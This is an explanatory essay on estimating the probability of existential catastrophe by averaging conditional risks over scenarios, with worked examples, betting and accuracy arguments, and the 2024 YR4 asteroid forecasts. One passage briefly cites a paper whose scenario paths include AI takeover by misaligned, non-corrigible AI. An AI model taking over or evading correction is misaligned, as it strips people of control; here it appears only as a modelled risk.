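# The probability of existential catastrophe as an average over scenarios

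## Scenarios, weights and the overall probability

An existential catastrophe is an event that cuts humanity's future short or permanently destroys most of what that future could have held. There are no past cases from which to estimate its probability, which may be tiny or very large depending on facts that nobody yet knows, such as how hard a new technology is to control or how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere. One way to estimate it is to list the possible scenarios, judge how likely each is and how likely the catastrophe would be in each, and take an average. The average must weight the probability of catastrophe in each scenario by the probability of that scenario, according to an elementary theorem called the law of total probability.

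ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the research, takes the usual definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an existential risk threatens either to bring intelligent life from Earth to a premature end or to do drastic and permanent damage to what it could go on to become. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is too narrow. Humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only at the heat death of the universe, so only an early extinction can count. And some outcomes that leave people alive look about as bad. A small remnant might live at subsistence level after a nuclear war, with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world. One of her solutions is to use premature extinction as a benchmark and to count any event that is nearly as bad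 or worse. (This assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some ethical views deny.)

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe needs to specify the period it covers and what counts as a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh compares the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in six for an existential catastrophe in the coming century with a figure of 19% from a 2008 survey of experts. The two figures are close, but the survey figure is for extinction before 2100, a narrower event over a slightly shorter period.

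### The law of total probability

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A *scenario* is a way the world might be that bears on the catastrophe. The scenarios must be mutually exclusive (no two can be true together) and jointly exhaustive (at least one must be true). A scenario's *weight* is the credence a person gives it, and its *conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe if that scenario is true. The scenarios, with their weights and conditional risks, make up a *mixture*.

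*Coherence* is the requirement that a person's credences fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians take it to require at least three things: no credence is negative, the credences in the possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any claim equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim is true (additivity). Philosophers defend these rules with arguments about betting and accuracy, but the theorem needs only the rules.

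Write C for the catastrophe, S₁ to Sₙ for the scenarios, wᵢ for the weight of scenario Sᵢ and rᵢ for its conditional risk. If the catastrophe happens, it happens in exactly one scenario, so by additivity

P(C) = P(C and S₁) + P(C and S₂) + … + P(C and Sₙ).

The definition of conditional probability is P(C | Sᵢ) = P(C and Sᵢ) / P(Sᵢ). Multiplying both sides by P(Sᵢ) gives P(C and Sᵢ) = wᵢrᵢ, and therefore

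P(C) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

This is the law of total probability, and the sum on the right is the *overall probability*. Because the weights sum to 1, it is a weighted average of the conditional risks, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest. A scenario with weight 0 adds nothing to the sum.

Philosophers disagree about the status of the second step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, it is debatable whether the ratio formula defines conditional credence or states a norm that conditional credences ought to meet. Nobody can violate a definition, but if the formula is a norm, a person can hold weights, conditional risks and an overall figure that do not match, and the theorem then works as a check. If someone who accepts the norm has been telling people 2% and finds that their scenarios average to 12%,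 they have to change at least one of the weights, the conditional risks or the overall figure.

The risk analysts Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel call much the same procedure the "whole evidence Bayesian approach". The assessor divides the risk into mutually exclusive threats, then judges how probable each threat is and how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) like the approach because other people can see the parts and revise them one at a time. But they found that nobody had yet applied it well to existential risk.

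### An example with three scenarios

Suppose a person wants to estimate the probability that a new and possibly dangerous technology leads to an existential catastrophe this century. She thinks the technology will most likely be easy to manage (the mild scenario), but it may be troublesome (the middling scenario), and there is some chance that it is close to unmanageable (the severe scenario). The technology and her numbers are invented for illustration.

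| Scenario | Weight | Conditional risk | Weight × risk | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 5% |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 26% |
| Severe | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 69% |
| All | 1.0 | | 0.116 | 100% |

Her overall probability is 0.116. The severe scenario accounts for 69% of it, although she considers that scenario the least likely, at 10%. Doubling the conditional risk in the mild scenario, from 0.01 to 0.02, would raise the total only to 0.122. Moving 10 percentage points of credence from the mild scenario to the severe one would raise it to 0.195.

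No scenario in the table has a risk of 0.116. It helps to have a symbol for the risk that would be right if she knew more. Let Q be the conditional risk of whichever scenario is actual. She does not know which one that is, so for her Q is a random variable: it equals 0.01 with probability 0.6, 0.10 with probability 0.3 and 0.80 with probability 0.1. The expectation of a random variable is the sum of its values, each multiplied by its probability. For Q that sum is

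E(Q) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ = P(C),

which is the overall probability again.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reached the same result from decision analysis, using the failure of nuclear power plants as his example. He took uncertainty about a probability to mean uncertainty about a "definitive number", one that a person would adopt as the probability on learning it. Q fits that description, provided she learns only which scenario is actual. Howard concluded that consistency requires using the mean of the definitive number as the probability of a single event, and he rejected the median, which others had suggested.

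In the example, the weighted median of Q is 0.01 because the mild scenario holds more than half the weight. The median would still be 0.01 if the conditional risk in the severe scenario were 0.02, or if it were 1. The median describes a typical scenario, but it is not a person's probability of catastrophe, because it leaves out everything she believes about how dangerous the severe scenario is.

### How much the average hides

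The *spread* of a mixture is the variance of Q, which is the weighted average of the squared distances between the conditional risks and the overall probability. Here the spread is 0.0536. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.23, twice the overall probability.

The spread is one part of a larger total. Score the catastrophe as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. An outcome of this kind with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and within a scenario whose conditional risk is Q the variance is Q(1 − Q). The two levels fit together as follows:

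p(1 − p) = E[Q(1 − Q)] + Var(Q).

The identity holds because the average variance within scenarios is E(Q) − E(Q²), or p − E(Q²), the variance of Q is E(Q²) − p², and their sum is p − p². With the numbers above, the two parts are 0.0489 and 0.0536, which add up to 0.1025. Slightly more than half of her uncertainty about the outcome comes from not knowing which scenario she is in. The rest would remain, on average, if she found out.

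The left-hand side depends only on p, so the overall probability determines the total but not how it is divided. Someone who recognises only one scenario, with a conditional risk of 0.116, has the same overall probability, and the variance of Q is zero. Someone who gives weight 0.116 to a scenario in which catastrophe is certain and weight 0.884 to one in which it is impossible also has that overall probability, but the variance of Q is 0.1025, which is the entire total. Every division between these extremes is also possible.

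The spread also depends on how finely the assessor divides the possibilities, so it is meaningful only relative to a stated list of scenarios. Suppose our assessor splits the severe scenario in two, with weight 0.08 on a version that certainly ends in catastrophe and 0.02 on a version that certainly does not. Her overall probability is still 0.116, but the standard deviation of Q rises from 0.23 to 0.26. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on transformative AI and economic growth, divides the future into five paths according to whether transformative AI arrives, whether AI takes over, and whether the AI that takes over is well aligned and corrigible (open to correction by people). Two of the paths end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the probability of doom is the sum of their probabilities. Because each path is followed to its outcome, every conditional risk is 0 or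 1, and the spread is as large as it can be for a given total. That spread does not measure how much the paper's authors could hope to learn.

### Overlaps, gaps and the catch-all scenario

The derivation used both conditions on the list, and in practice people break both. If scenarios overlap, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints that may overlap: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. A person might give 0.05 to extinction, 0.06 to irreversible collapse and 0.03 to both happening, with collapse coming first and the survivors dying out later. The probability of at least one of the two is then 0.08, but adding the first two figures gives 0.11.

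Causes can overlap, just as endpoints can. "A great-power war" and "an engineered pandemic" cannot be separate scenarios, because both could happen in the same century. Dividing them into war alone, pandemic alone, both, and neither removes the overlap. This is tedious, because ten such factors make 1,024 combinations, but the combined cases can matter. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many of the hazards in the literature are unlikely to wipe out humanity in isolation and that one catastrophe could weaken the response to the next.

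Gaps are harder to repair, since nobody can list what they have not thought of. Suppose the assessor in the example decides that her three scenarios cover only 95% of the possibilities, and shrinks their weights in proportion. They now contribute 0.95 × 0.116, which is 0.110. If she stops there, she in effect assumes that the missing 5% carries no risk. If she scales the weights back up to sum to 1, she returns to 0.116 and assumes that the unlisted cases are as dangerous on average as the listed ones. She may believe either, but she should notice that she is assuming it. To be coherent, she needs to add a *catch-all* scenario, "none of the above", with its own weight and conditional risk. With a weight of 0.05 and a conditional risk of 0.5, it would bring her overall probability to 0.135. Across all possible conditional risks, the total runs from 0.110 to 0.160.

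The statistician G. A. Barnard argues in *The Bayesian “catch-all” factor* (2014) that a list of hypotheses can always be completed with "something else", provided that one can in good faith call "something else" rather improbable. That condition is doubtful for existential risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that technologies nobody has yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction. If that is right, the catch-all may deserve both a large weight and a high conditional risk.

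Many philosophers make the deeper complaint that no weight for the catch-all could be justified, because "something else" has no theory or mechanism to judge it by, as a named scenario does. Some of them conclude that it should have an indefinite credence or none. Others would confine a person's credences to the possibilities she has actually thought of. Under that second policy, 0.116 is the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the list is complete, and the policy gives no probability without that assumption. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, sets out the complaint and rejects it. She argues that a person who thinks of a new possibility is splitting an old one. In her example, someone with a wrapped book wonders whether it is a novel or poetry and has never heard of short stories. On learning of them, this person separates "short stories" from what had been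 "something else". A newly imagined route to catastrophe would likewise take its weight from the catch-all. The account doesn't settle how large the catch-all's weight should have been to begin with, and this is probably the least secure number in any mixture of this kind.

### What the numbers rest on

The theorem combines weights and conditional risks, which have to be estimated separately. For natural hazards, researchers can draw on data. Astronomers have tracked most of the large near-Earth asteroids, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. For human-made hazards, researchers extrapolate from smaller events, multiply probabilities along a chain of steps, adapt scientific models or ask experts. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed relied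 at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Even more formal methods can produce very different results. Two estimates of the danger from influenza research used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh says robust figures are hard to obtain because some of the events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and several may interact. Some critics think these problems make the estimates unusable, and one essay for policymakers is titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Beard and colleagues prefer to improve the estimates, chiefly through structured questioning of experts, because governments and researchers still have to set priorities among risks. In the three-scenario example, the figure that most needs such scrutiny is the weight of 0.1 on the severe scenario. If it should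 have been 0.05, with the difference going to the mild scenario, the overall probability falls from 0.116 to about 0.077.

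## A coin of unknown bias: why the average is the coherent credence

A person may follow the arithmetic behind an overall probability but still hesitate to adopt the result as her credence, because she is certain that the risk in the actual scenario is some other number. The same worry arises with a coin of unknown bias, where the answers are easy to check.

Suppose someone has two coins and is certain that the first is fair. The second came from a joke shop, and she is certain that it has either two heads or two tails, with a credence of 1/2 in each. For the joke coin, the law of total probability gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, so her credence in heads on the first toss is 1/2 for both coins. The statistician L. J. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, used a trick penny to show that someone can be sure that the probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2 without thinking the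 coin is fair.

The coins differ over two tosses. Two heads in a row have probability 1/4 with the fair coin and 1/2 with the joke coin, since they are certain if the joke coin is two-headed and impossible if it is two-tailed. After she sees one head, her credence in another stays at 1/2 for the fair coin and rises to 1 for the joke coin.

A third coin lies between these two. Its *bias*, meaning its probability of heads, could be anything from 0 to 1, and she thinks no value likelier than any other. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, a prior being a person's credences before the evidence comes in. With a continuous range of biases, the sum over scenarios becomes an integral:

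P(n heads in a row) = ∫₀¹ qⁿ dq = 1/(n + 1).

Three heads in a row therefore have probability 1/4 and four have probability 1/5. After seeing three heads, her credence in a fourth is 1/5 divided by 1/4, which is 4/5.

| Coin | Heads on first toss | Heads on first two tosses | Another head after one | Another head after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Uniform prior | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
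| Two-headed or two-tailed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The later columns differ because of the spread. If Q is the coin's actual bias and p is her credence in heads on the first toss, the probability of two heads is E(Q²), which equals p² + Var(Q). The variance is 0 for the fair coin, 1/12 under the uniform prior and 1/4 for the joke coin, and adding each to p² = 1/4 gives the third column. Spread matters in the same way for a danger that humanity must survive century after century. But extinction can happen only once, so the probability of extinction within one stated period, like the probability of heads on the first toss, depends only on the average.

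### Betting against someone who departs from the average

The best-known argument that she must use the average, rather than some other number between the lowest and highest risks, involves bets. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it.

Take a mixture of two scenarios with equal weights. The mild scenario has a conditional risk of 0.1 and the severe one a conditional risk of 0.5, so the average is 0.3. The agent accepts all these numbers but gives the catastrophe a credence of 0.2, perhaps because the severe scenario strikes her as too speculative to count in full. Suppose also that her credence in a claim is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. A *conditional* ticket works in the same way, except that the seller refunds the price if the condition turns out false. A bookmaker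 who knows nothing more than she does can offer her four trades, each at her own price:

1. She sells a ticket on the catastrophe for 0.20.
2. She buys a ticket on the catastrophe, conditional on the mild scenario, for 0.10.
3. She buys a ticket on the catastrophe, conditional on the severe scenario, for 0.50.
4. She buys, for 0.20, a ticket that pays 0.40 if the severe scenario is actual.

Her gains and losses are as follows.

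| Trade | Mild, catastrophe | Mild, no catastrophe | Severe, catastrophe | Severe, no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| 2 | +0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She loses 0.10 whatever happens. In the first trade she sold a ticket on the catastrophe for 0.20, and the last three trades together amount to buying the same ticket for 0.30, which is the average. If she had priced the catastrophe at 0.40, the bookmaker would have reversed all four trades and again taken 0.10 from her. The guaranteed loss disappears if she prices it at 0.30.

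A set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss is a *Dutch book*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the general theorem is that anyone whose betting prices violate the probability axioms is vulnerable to a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. Without this converse, avoiding a Dutch book would be no reason to obey the axioms.

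The argument is weak as a warning about losing money. The agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker who can exploit her. The bookmaker could also take the opposite side of every trade and give her a sure gain of 0.10. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this possibility to construct a parallel "Czech Book" argument for violating the axioms. He answered it by assuming that agents accept bets they consider fair or better than fair, so a coherent agent would also take the sure gain.

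The argument is more persuasive as a way of exposing a contradiction. The agent puts two prices on the same ticket and loses the difference. Ramsey and de Finetti both understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. Some incoherence may be excusable, such as a middling credence in a theorem nobody has proved yet, but that excuse doesn't apply here because averaging 0.1 and 0.5 is easy.

Bets on human extinction have a further defect, because nobody would be alive to collect. A seller would never have to pay out, so a sensible buyer would offer nothing. The prices people would accept are therefore very weak evidence of their credences. We can imagine an outsider who settles the bets afterwards, but another argument for the average needs no bets.

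### Accuracy

Score a credence x in the catastrophe by its squared distance from the truth. The penalty is (1 − x)² if the catastrophe happens and x² if it does not. In a scenario with conditional risk r, the expected penalty is

r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x² = (x − r)² + r(1 − r).

Now average this over the scenarios. The average of (x − Q)² is (x − p)² + Var(Q), where p is the overall probability, and the variance of Q and the average variance within scenarios add up to p(1 − p). The expected penalty is therefore

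(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on x, and it is smallest when x equals p. With risks of 0.1 and 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a credence of 0.3, 0.22 for a credence of 0.2, and 0.25 if she adopts the risk from either scenario as if she knew that scenario was actual.

Squaring the distance from the truth matters. If the penalty were the distance itself, the expected penalty would be p + x(1 − 2p), and anyone who thought the catastrophe less likely than not would do best to give it a credence of 0. Plain distance would therefore reward someone for ignoring good evidence that the risk is 0.3, which is a reason to reject it as a measure of accuracy for credences. Logarithmic penalties, another common choice, also favour p.

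A stubborn agent might object that the calculation is circular, because it combines her weights and conditional risks into an expectation, which she has refused to do. A different accuracy argument does not use expectations. Her weights and conditional risks commit her to a credence of 0.05 in "mild scenario and catastrophe" and 0.25 in "severe scenario and catastrophe", but her credence in the catastrophe is 0.2. Suppose she replaces these three credences with 0.017, 0.217 and 0.233 (rounded). The sum of the three squared errors then falls by about 0.0033 whether there is a catastrophe in the mild scenario, a catastrophe in the severe scenario, or no catastrophe. She can therefore know, without knowing which of these is the case, that the new credences are together closer to the truth than the old ones.

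Geometry explains the improvement. Her three credences are the coordinates of a point, and each possible outcome is also a point, whose coordinates are the truth values (1 or 0) of the three claims. In every outcome, the truth value of "catastrophe" is the sum of the truth values of the two narrower claims, so all the outcomes lie on one plane. Her credences lie off that plane, so moving them to the nearest point on it brings them closer to every outcome.

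### Which opinion should give way?

The move changes all three numbers, so the improved credence in the catastrophe is 0.233 rather than 0.3. Her credence should be 0.3 only if she keeps her weights and conditional risks. Neither this argument nor the Dutch book is enough to tell which of her opinions was wrong.

Savage considered this omission a shortcoming of the theory. In his example, a person thinks all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally probable, but also thinks four or five heads are more probable than heads on the first two tosses. The first opinion implies probabilities of 6/32 and 8/32, so it contradicts the second. Most people would keep the first and drop the second. He thought this was because we feel surer of some probabilities than of others and give up the ones we are unsure of, although he had no precise account of what "sure" means.

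The same consideration usually favours the scenario calculation. Savage quotes de Finetti's remark that the rules of probability are useful because a direct estimate is not always possible. The rules let us replace a hard judgment with easier ones. A person who has thought carefully about each scenario but only guessed at the total has good reason to revise it. She has much less reason to do so if her doubts are about the scenarios themselves.

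Savage saw two difficulties with making "sure" precise by giving probabilities to the probabilities. The first, which Max Woodbury pointed out to him, is that if the probability of an event is itself uncertain, it has an expectation. This "composite" probability would serve the purpose the second-order probabilities were meant to serve, so nothing would have been gained. The second is that the new probabilities may be uncertain too, and would need a third level, then a fourth, and so on without end.

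Woodbury's objection does not affect the averaging, because the composite probability is just the overall probability. Suppose the agent finds weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for the severe scenario equally plausible. These give totals of 0.26 and 0.34, which average to 0.30, the same total she would get from a weight of 0.5. Further levels of uncertainty change the result only if they change the average weights or the average conditional risks. It is still unclear whether a probability of a probability means anything, and whether it can express the difference between sure and unsure opinions.

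### What is a probability of a probability?

The phrase can refer to a person's uncertainty about the world or about her own mind. The philosopher David Lewis discussed the first kind in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. He believed that there are objective chances as well as credences. A tritium atom, for instance, has a certain chance of decaying within a year, whatever anyone believes about it. People can have credences about chances, as they can about any other facts. Lewis preferred not to call these credences "second order probabilities" because that suggests a single kind of probability applied to itself.

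He connected the two kinds with a rule that he called the *Principal Principle*. Let X be the claim that the chance of an outcome A is x, and let E be any further evidence that is *admissible*, which means roughly that it bears on A only by way of A's chance. For any reasonable initial credence function Cr,

Cr(A | X and E) = x.

In one of his examples, a person has a credence of 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Under the principle, her credence in heads on each supposition should equal the supposed chance. By the law of total probability, her overall credence in heads should then be the average of the three chances, weighted by her credence in each, which is 62%.

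However, the average does not depend on Lewis's belief in objective chances. A scenario such as "the new technology is close to unmanageable" may be a claim about engineering, with no objective chance of catastrophe. The risk given that scenario is then a conditional credence. In Gaifman's (2016) *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, the uncertain "true" probability may be an objective chance, the probability an expert would give, or the probability the person would reach with more knowledge. The last is closest to the Q of a scenario mixture.

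Uncertainty about one's own credence is different from uncertainty about which scenario is actual. Uchii's *Higher Order Probabilities and Coherence* extends the betting idea of coherence to credences about credences and derives an extra axiom: a person's credence in a claim is p if and only if she is certain that her credence is p. On this view, a coherent person never wonders what her own credences are, and Savage's hierarchy becomes trivial because she is certain at every level above the first. Real people do wonder, and someone who suspects herself of an unconscious bias may be right to, but that is a question about her psychology. Someone who says that the risk is "0.1 or 0.5, I don't know which" normally means that she doesn't know which scenario is actual.

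In *Higher Order Probabilities*, Kyburg (1987) argued that higher-order probabilities are never needed, because a single joint distribution can always replace them. In the scenario case, the joint distribution assigns 0.05, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.25 to the four combinations of scenario and outcome in the betting table, and everything in the mixture follows from those four numbers.

In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl extended this point to explain what being unsure of a probability means. He compares a coin from someone's pocket with one that a crooked gambler minted in his basement. We might believe that the gambler's coin is fair with probability 0.8, and assign probability 0.1 each to its being loaded to land heads 60% of the time and loaded to land tails 60% of the time. The probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins.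 Being unsure about the gambler's coin means recognising possibilities that are fairly likely and would change the 0.5 considerably if true. Pearl called these possibilities *contingencies*, following de Finetti. The same model gives both the average and the variance around it, here 0.002, so there is no need to attach a separate probability to the probability.

This answers Savage's regress, because any doubt that bears on the estimate is a doubt about some fact and can go into the list of contingencies. The list ends when the person can think of no more facts that matter. This also partly answers his complaint about "sure" and "unsure", because the width of the distribution measures how far an estimate might move.

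In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Brian Skyrms (2006) kept higher-order credences and applied coherence to how a person's opinions change over time. He derived the martingale property, which requires a person's credence today to equal her expectation of her credence tomorrow. Suppose the agent with the two scenarios will learn tomorrow which one is actual. Her credence in the catastrophe will then be 0.1 or 0.5, with an expected value of 0.3. If she holds 0.2 today, she expects to raise it by 0.1 and has no reason to wait. Skyrms's result is more general, since it assumes no particular model of how she will learn.

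A betting argument also supports moving from 1/2 to 4/5 after three heads. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes three bets that together lose an agent two cents however events turn out, although she cannot make the third at the same time as the first two. An agent is open to a guaranteed loss of this kind if she plans to revise her credences in a way that conflicts with her present conditional credences. Her initial credences therefore already commit her to the update, which makes it more than a statistical convention.

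### An unknown bias without objective chances

Savage thought that science needed no concept of probability other than the personal one. On this view, a probability is a person's own degree of belief, which she can find only by questioning herself. It is therefore unclear what she doesn't know about a coin when she says its bias is unknown.

De Finetti's answer starts from a judgment about sequences. A sequence of tosses is *exchangeable* for a person if the probability she gives to any pattern depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, and not on their order. Most people would regard the tosses of a strange coin in this way, so that heads-heads-tails is as probable for them as tails-heads-heads. The *representation theorem*, which de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, proved, is that for an infinite exchangeable sequence there is exactly one distribution M over the numbers from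 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

P(n given tosses all land heads) = ∫₀¹ qⁿ dM(q).

She therefore has the same credences as someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and spreads her belief over the possible values according to M. The mixture follows from her opinions about observable tosses. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes extensions that give mixtures of other standard statistical models.

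Statements about an unknown bias can now be translated into statements about personal probabilities. Savage explains that a statistician who is sure that a coin's bias is at most one half regards the tosses as exchangeable and gives n heads in a row a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, for every n. A person's probability that the proportion of heads in a very long run will fall in a given range is approximately the probability that M gives to that range.

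The theorem also implies that past tosses affect her credence about future ones unless M puts all its weight on a single value. If M gives a range of values no weight, no sequence of tosses can give it any. Likewise, evidence cannot raise the weight of a scenario that starts at 0 in a risk assessment, which is a good reason to give weight 0 only to impossible scenarios.

But the theorem concerns infinite sequences, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes that it fails for finite ones. If someone draws both balls from a bag that holds one white ball and one black, either order is equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable, but two white balls are impossible. A mixture would have to give E(Q) = 1/2 and E(Q²) = 0, and no distribution satisfies both.

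An existential catastrophe has no sequence of repetitions. A person's credence that it will happen this century fixes only the mean of Q, just as her credence about a single toss fixes only the mean of M. The rest of the mixture has to come from her beliefs about the scenarios, which are claims about how the world is, rather than from imagining a long series of catastrophes.

### Resilience and the weight of evidence

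Credence in heads starts at 1/2 for both the fair coin and the joke coin, but it is far more *resilient* for the fair coin, meaning that further evidence would move it less. Lewis describes someone who is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 50%. She then learns that its centre of mass is off-centre, that it has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses and that copies of it land heads about 90% of the time. Lewis says that if she remains certain about the chance, her credence in heads should stay at 50%, however unreasonable her certainty may be. But even her credence should rise close to 1 if a fairly reliable witness reports that the coin has already landed heads, because the report is evidence about the outcome itself, which makes it inadmissible.

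Low resilience does not change the price she should put on a single bet. Pearl writes that if someone forced him to bet on the next toss of a suspect coin, and he had no idea which way it was biased, he would bet as though it were fair. Many people would still rather bet on a coin they know is fair, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

The spread measures resilience only if the list of possibilities is well chosen. Pearl gives the example of a hidden bell that will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. If "the bell rings" and "the bell stays silent" counted as contingencies, the probability of heads would be 1 under the first and 0 under the second, and we would lose our confidence in the 50% figure. Hardly anyone reacts to the bell in this way. Pearl argues that contingencies must be causes of the event or alternative explanations of evidence we already have, and the bell is only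 an effect. Contingencies can also be too detailed. If a physicist included the exact speed and angle of every toss, almost all the probabilities would be 0 or 1. On this account, a list of catastrophe scenarios should name causes that people can understand and might discover, such as how hard a technology is to control, rather than outcomes.

The spread also does not depend on whether the evidence can be obtained. Pearl considers a hospital patient with a 10% chance of stomach cancer, whose answers to the doctor's questions would probably change that figure. If the patient refuses to answer, the doctor is no more confident in the 10% than before. By the same reasoning, an estimate of extinction risk does not become firmer just because the decisive facts cannot be investigated.

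The economist John Maynard Keynes had a related idea, the *weight* of an argument, which is the amount of relevant evidence behind it. (This is unrelated to scenario weights.) In *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, he says that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always increases the weight. A person with a uniform prior gives heads a credence of 1/2 before the first toss, and would move to 2/3 on seeing one head. If she watches 100 tosses and 50 land heads, her credence is again 1/2, but another head would now move it only to about 0.505. The weight of her evidence and the resilience of her credence have both increased. The philosopher Karl Popper based his "paradox of ideal evidence" on cases like this, in which a large body of evidence seems to make no difference to the probability.

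A credence can become less resilient as the weight of evidence behind it grows. Suppose someone learns that the gambler in Pearl's example tampered with his coin, but not which way he loaded it. She has more evidence, and her credence in heads is still 0.5. But the variance of Q has risen from 0.002 to 0.01, so seeing the coin land would now change her credence more. Research on a poorly understood danger could have the same effect if it ruled out the moderate scenarios and left the extreme ones.

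No measure of weight is generally accepted. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends Kyburg's suggestion that the imprecision of a probability can measure weight, and uses it to answer Popper's paradox. The suggestion requires a system in which evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Keynes was not sure that weight had much practical importance. More evidence is usually better, but he saw no clear principle for deciding when gathering it stops being worth the trouble. He returned to the idea in his later economics. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that he warned in the *General Theory* against relying heavily on matters that are "very uncertain", and added in a footnote that he did not mean "very improbable".

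## Asteroid 2024 YR4: a probability computed over possible orbits

For a few weeks in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a chance of up to 3% of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. They got that figure by averaging over scenarios. They could enumerate the possible orbits and calculate from the theory of gravity what would happen on each, and later observations settled whether the asteroid would hit. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to severely damage one region but far too small to endanger humanity.

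### From measured positions to a share of orbits

A telescope image gives an asteroid's position against the stars at one moment, with a small error. Astronomers fit an orbit to many such positions. Slightly different orbits fit almost as well, so they get a region of possible orbits, with the more probable ones near the best fit. *The effect of parallax and cadence on asteroid impact probabilities* (2014) describes how the monitoring systems fill this region with "virtual asteroids" and compute their future paths to search for impacts.

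*Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* (Kennedy, 2025) describes how one group of engineers calculated the asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth. They usually draw about 100,000 possible orbits. They project each one forward under the gravity of the Sun, the Moon, the planets and the largest asteroids, with small corrections for effects such as general relativity, and count how many hit the Earth. In one set of 10,000 orbits, 150 did, which gives a probability of 1.5%.

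Each orbit is a scenario in which the asteroid either hits Earth or misses, so its conditional risk is 1 or 0. The overall probability of impact is therefore the total weight of the orbits that hit. The computer draws more probable orbits more often, so the share of hits in the sample estimates that weight directly.

*The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (Wiegert, Brown and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to the Moon. Of 10,000 clones of the asteroid, 410 struck the Moon, which gives an impact probability of 4.1%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. The margin is the sampling error, √(0.041 × 0.959 / 10,000), or about 0.002. More clones would reduce this error, but narrowing the range of possible orbits would require new observations.

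The spread is therefore at its maximum, as in the five-path model of transformative AI. For the asteroid, though, the spread also measures how much astronomers could learn, because they could use telescopes to rule out wrong orbits.

### The collapse, and what remained for the Moon

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, and the monitoring centres almost immediately identified a possible impact in 2032. According to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), the probability of impact was about 0.5% and rising on 21 January, and it passed 1% on 27 January. On 29 January, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notice of a potential impact. The European Space Agency (ESA) estimated the probability at 1.8% on 6 February.

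A bright moon then stopped observations from 9 to 15 February (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2026). When the sky was dark again, the asteroid had faded so much that astronomers needed some of the largest telescopes on Earth to follow it. On 18 February the probability of an Earth impact peaked at 3.1% in NASA's calculation and 2.8% in ESA's. It then fell quickly (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). The table gives NASA's figures for both the Earth and the Moon.

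| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| June 2025 | none | 4.3% |
| 5 March 2026 | none | none |

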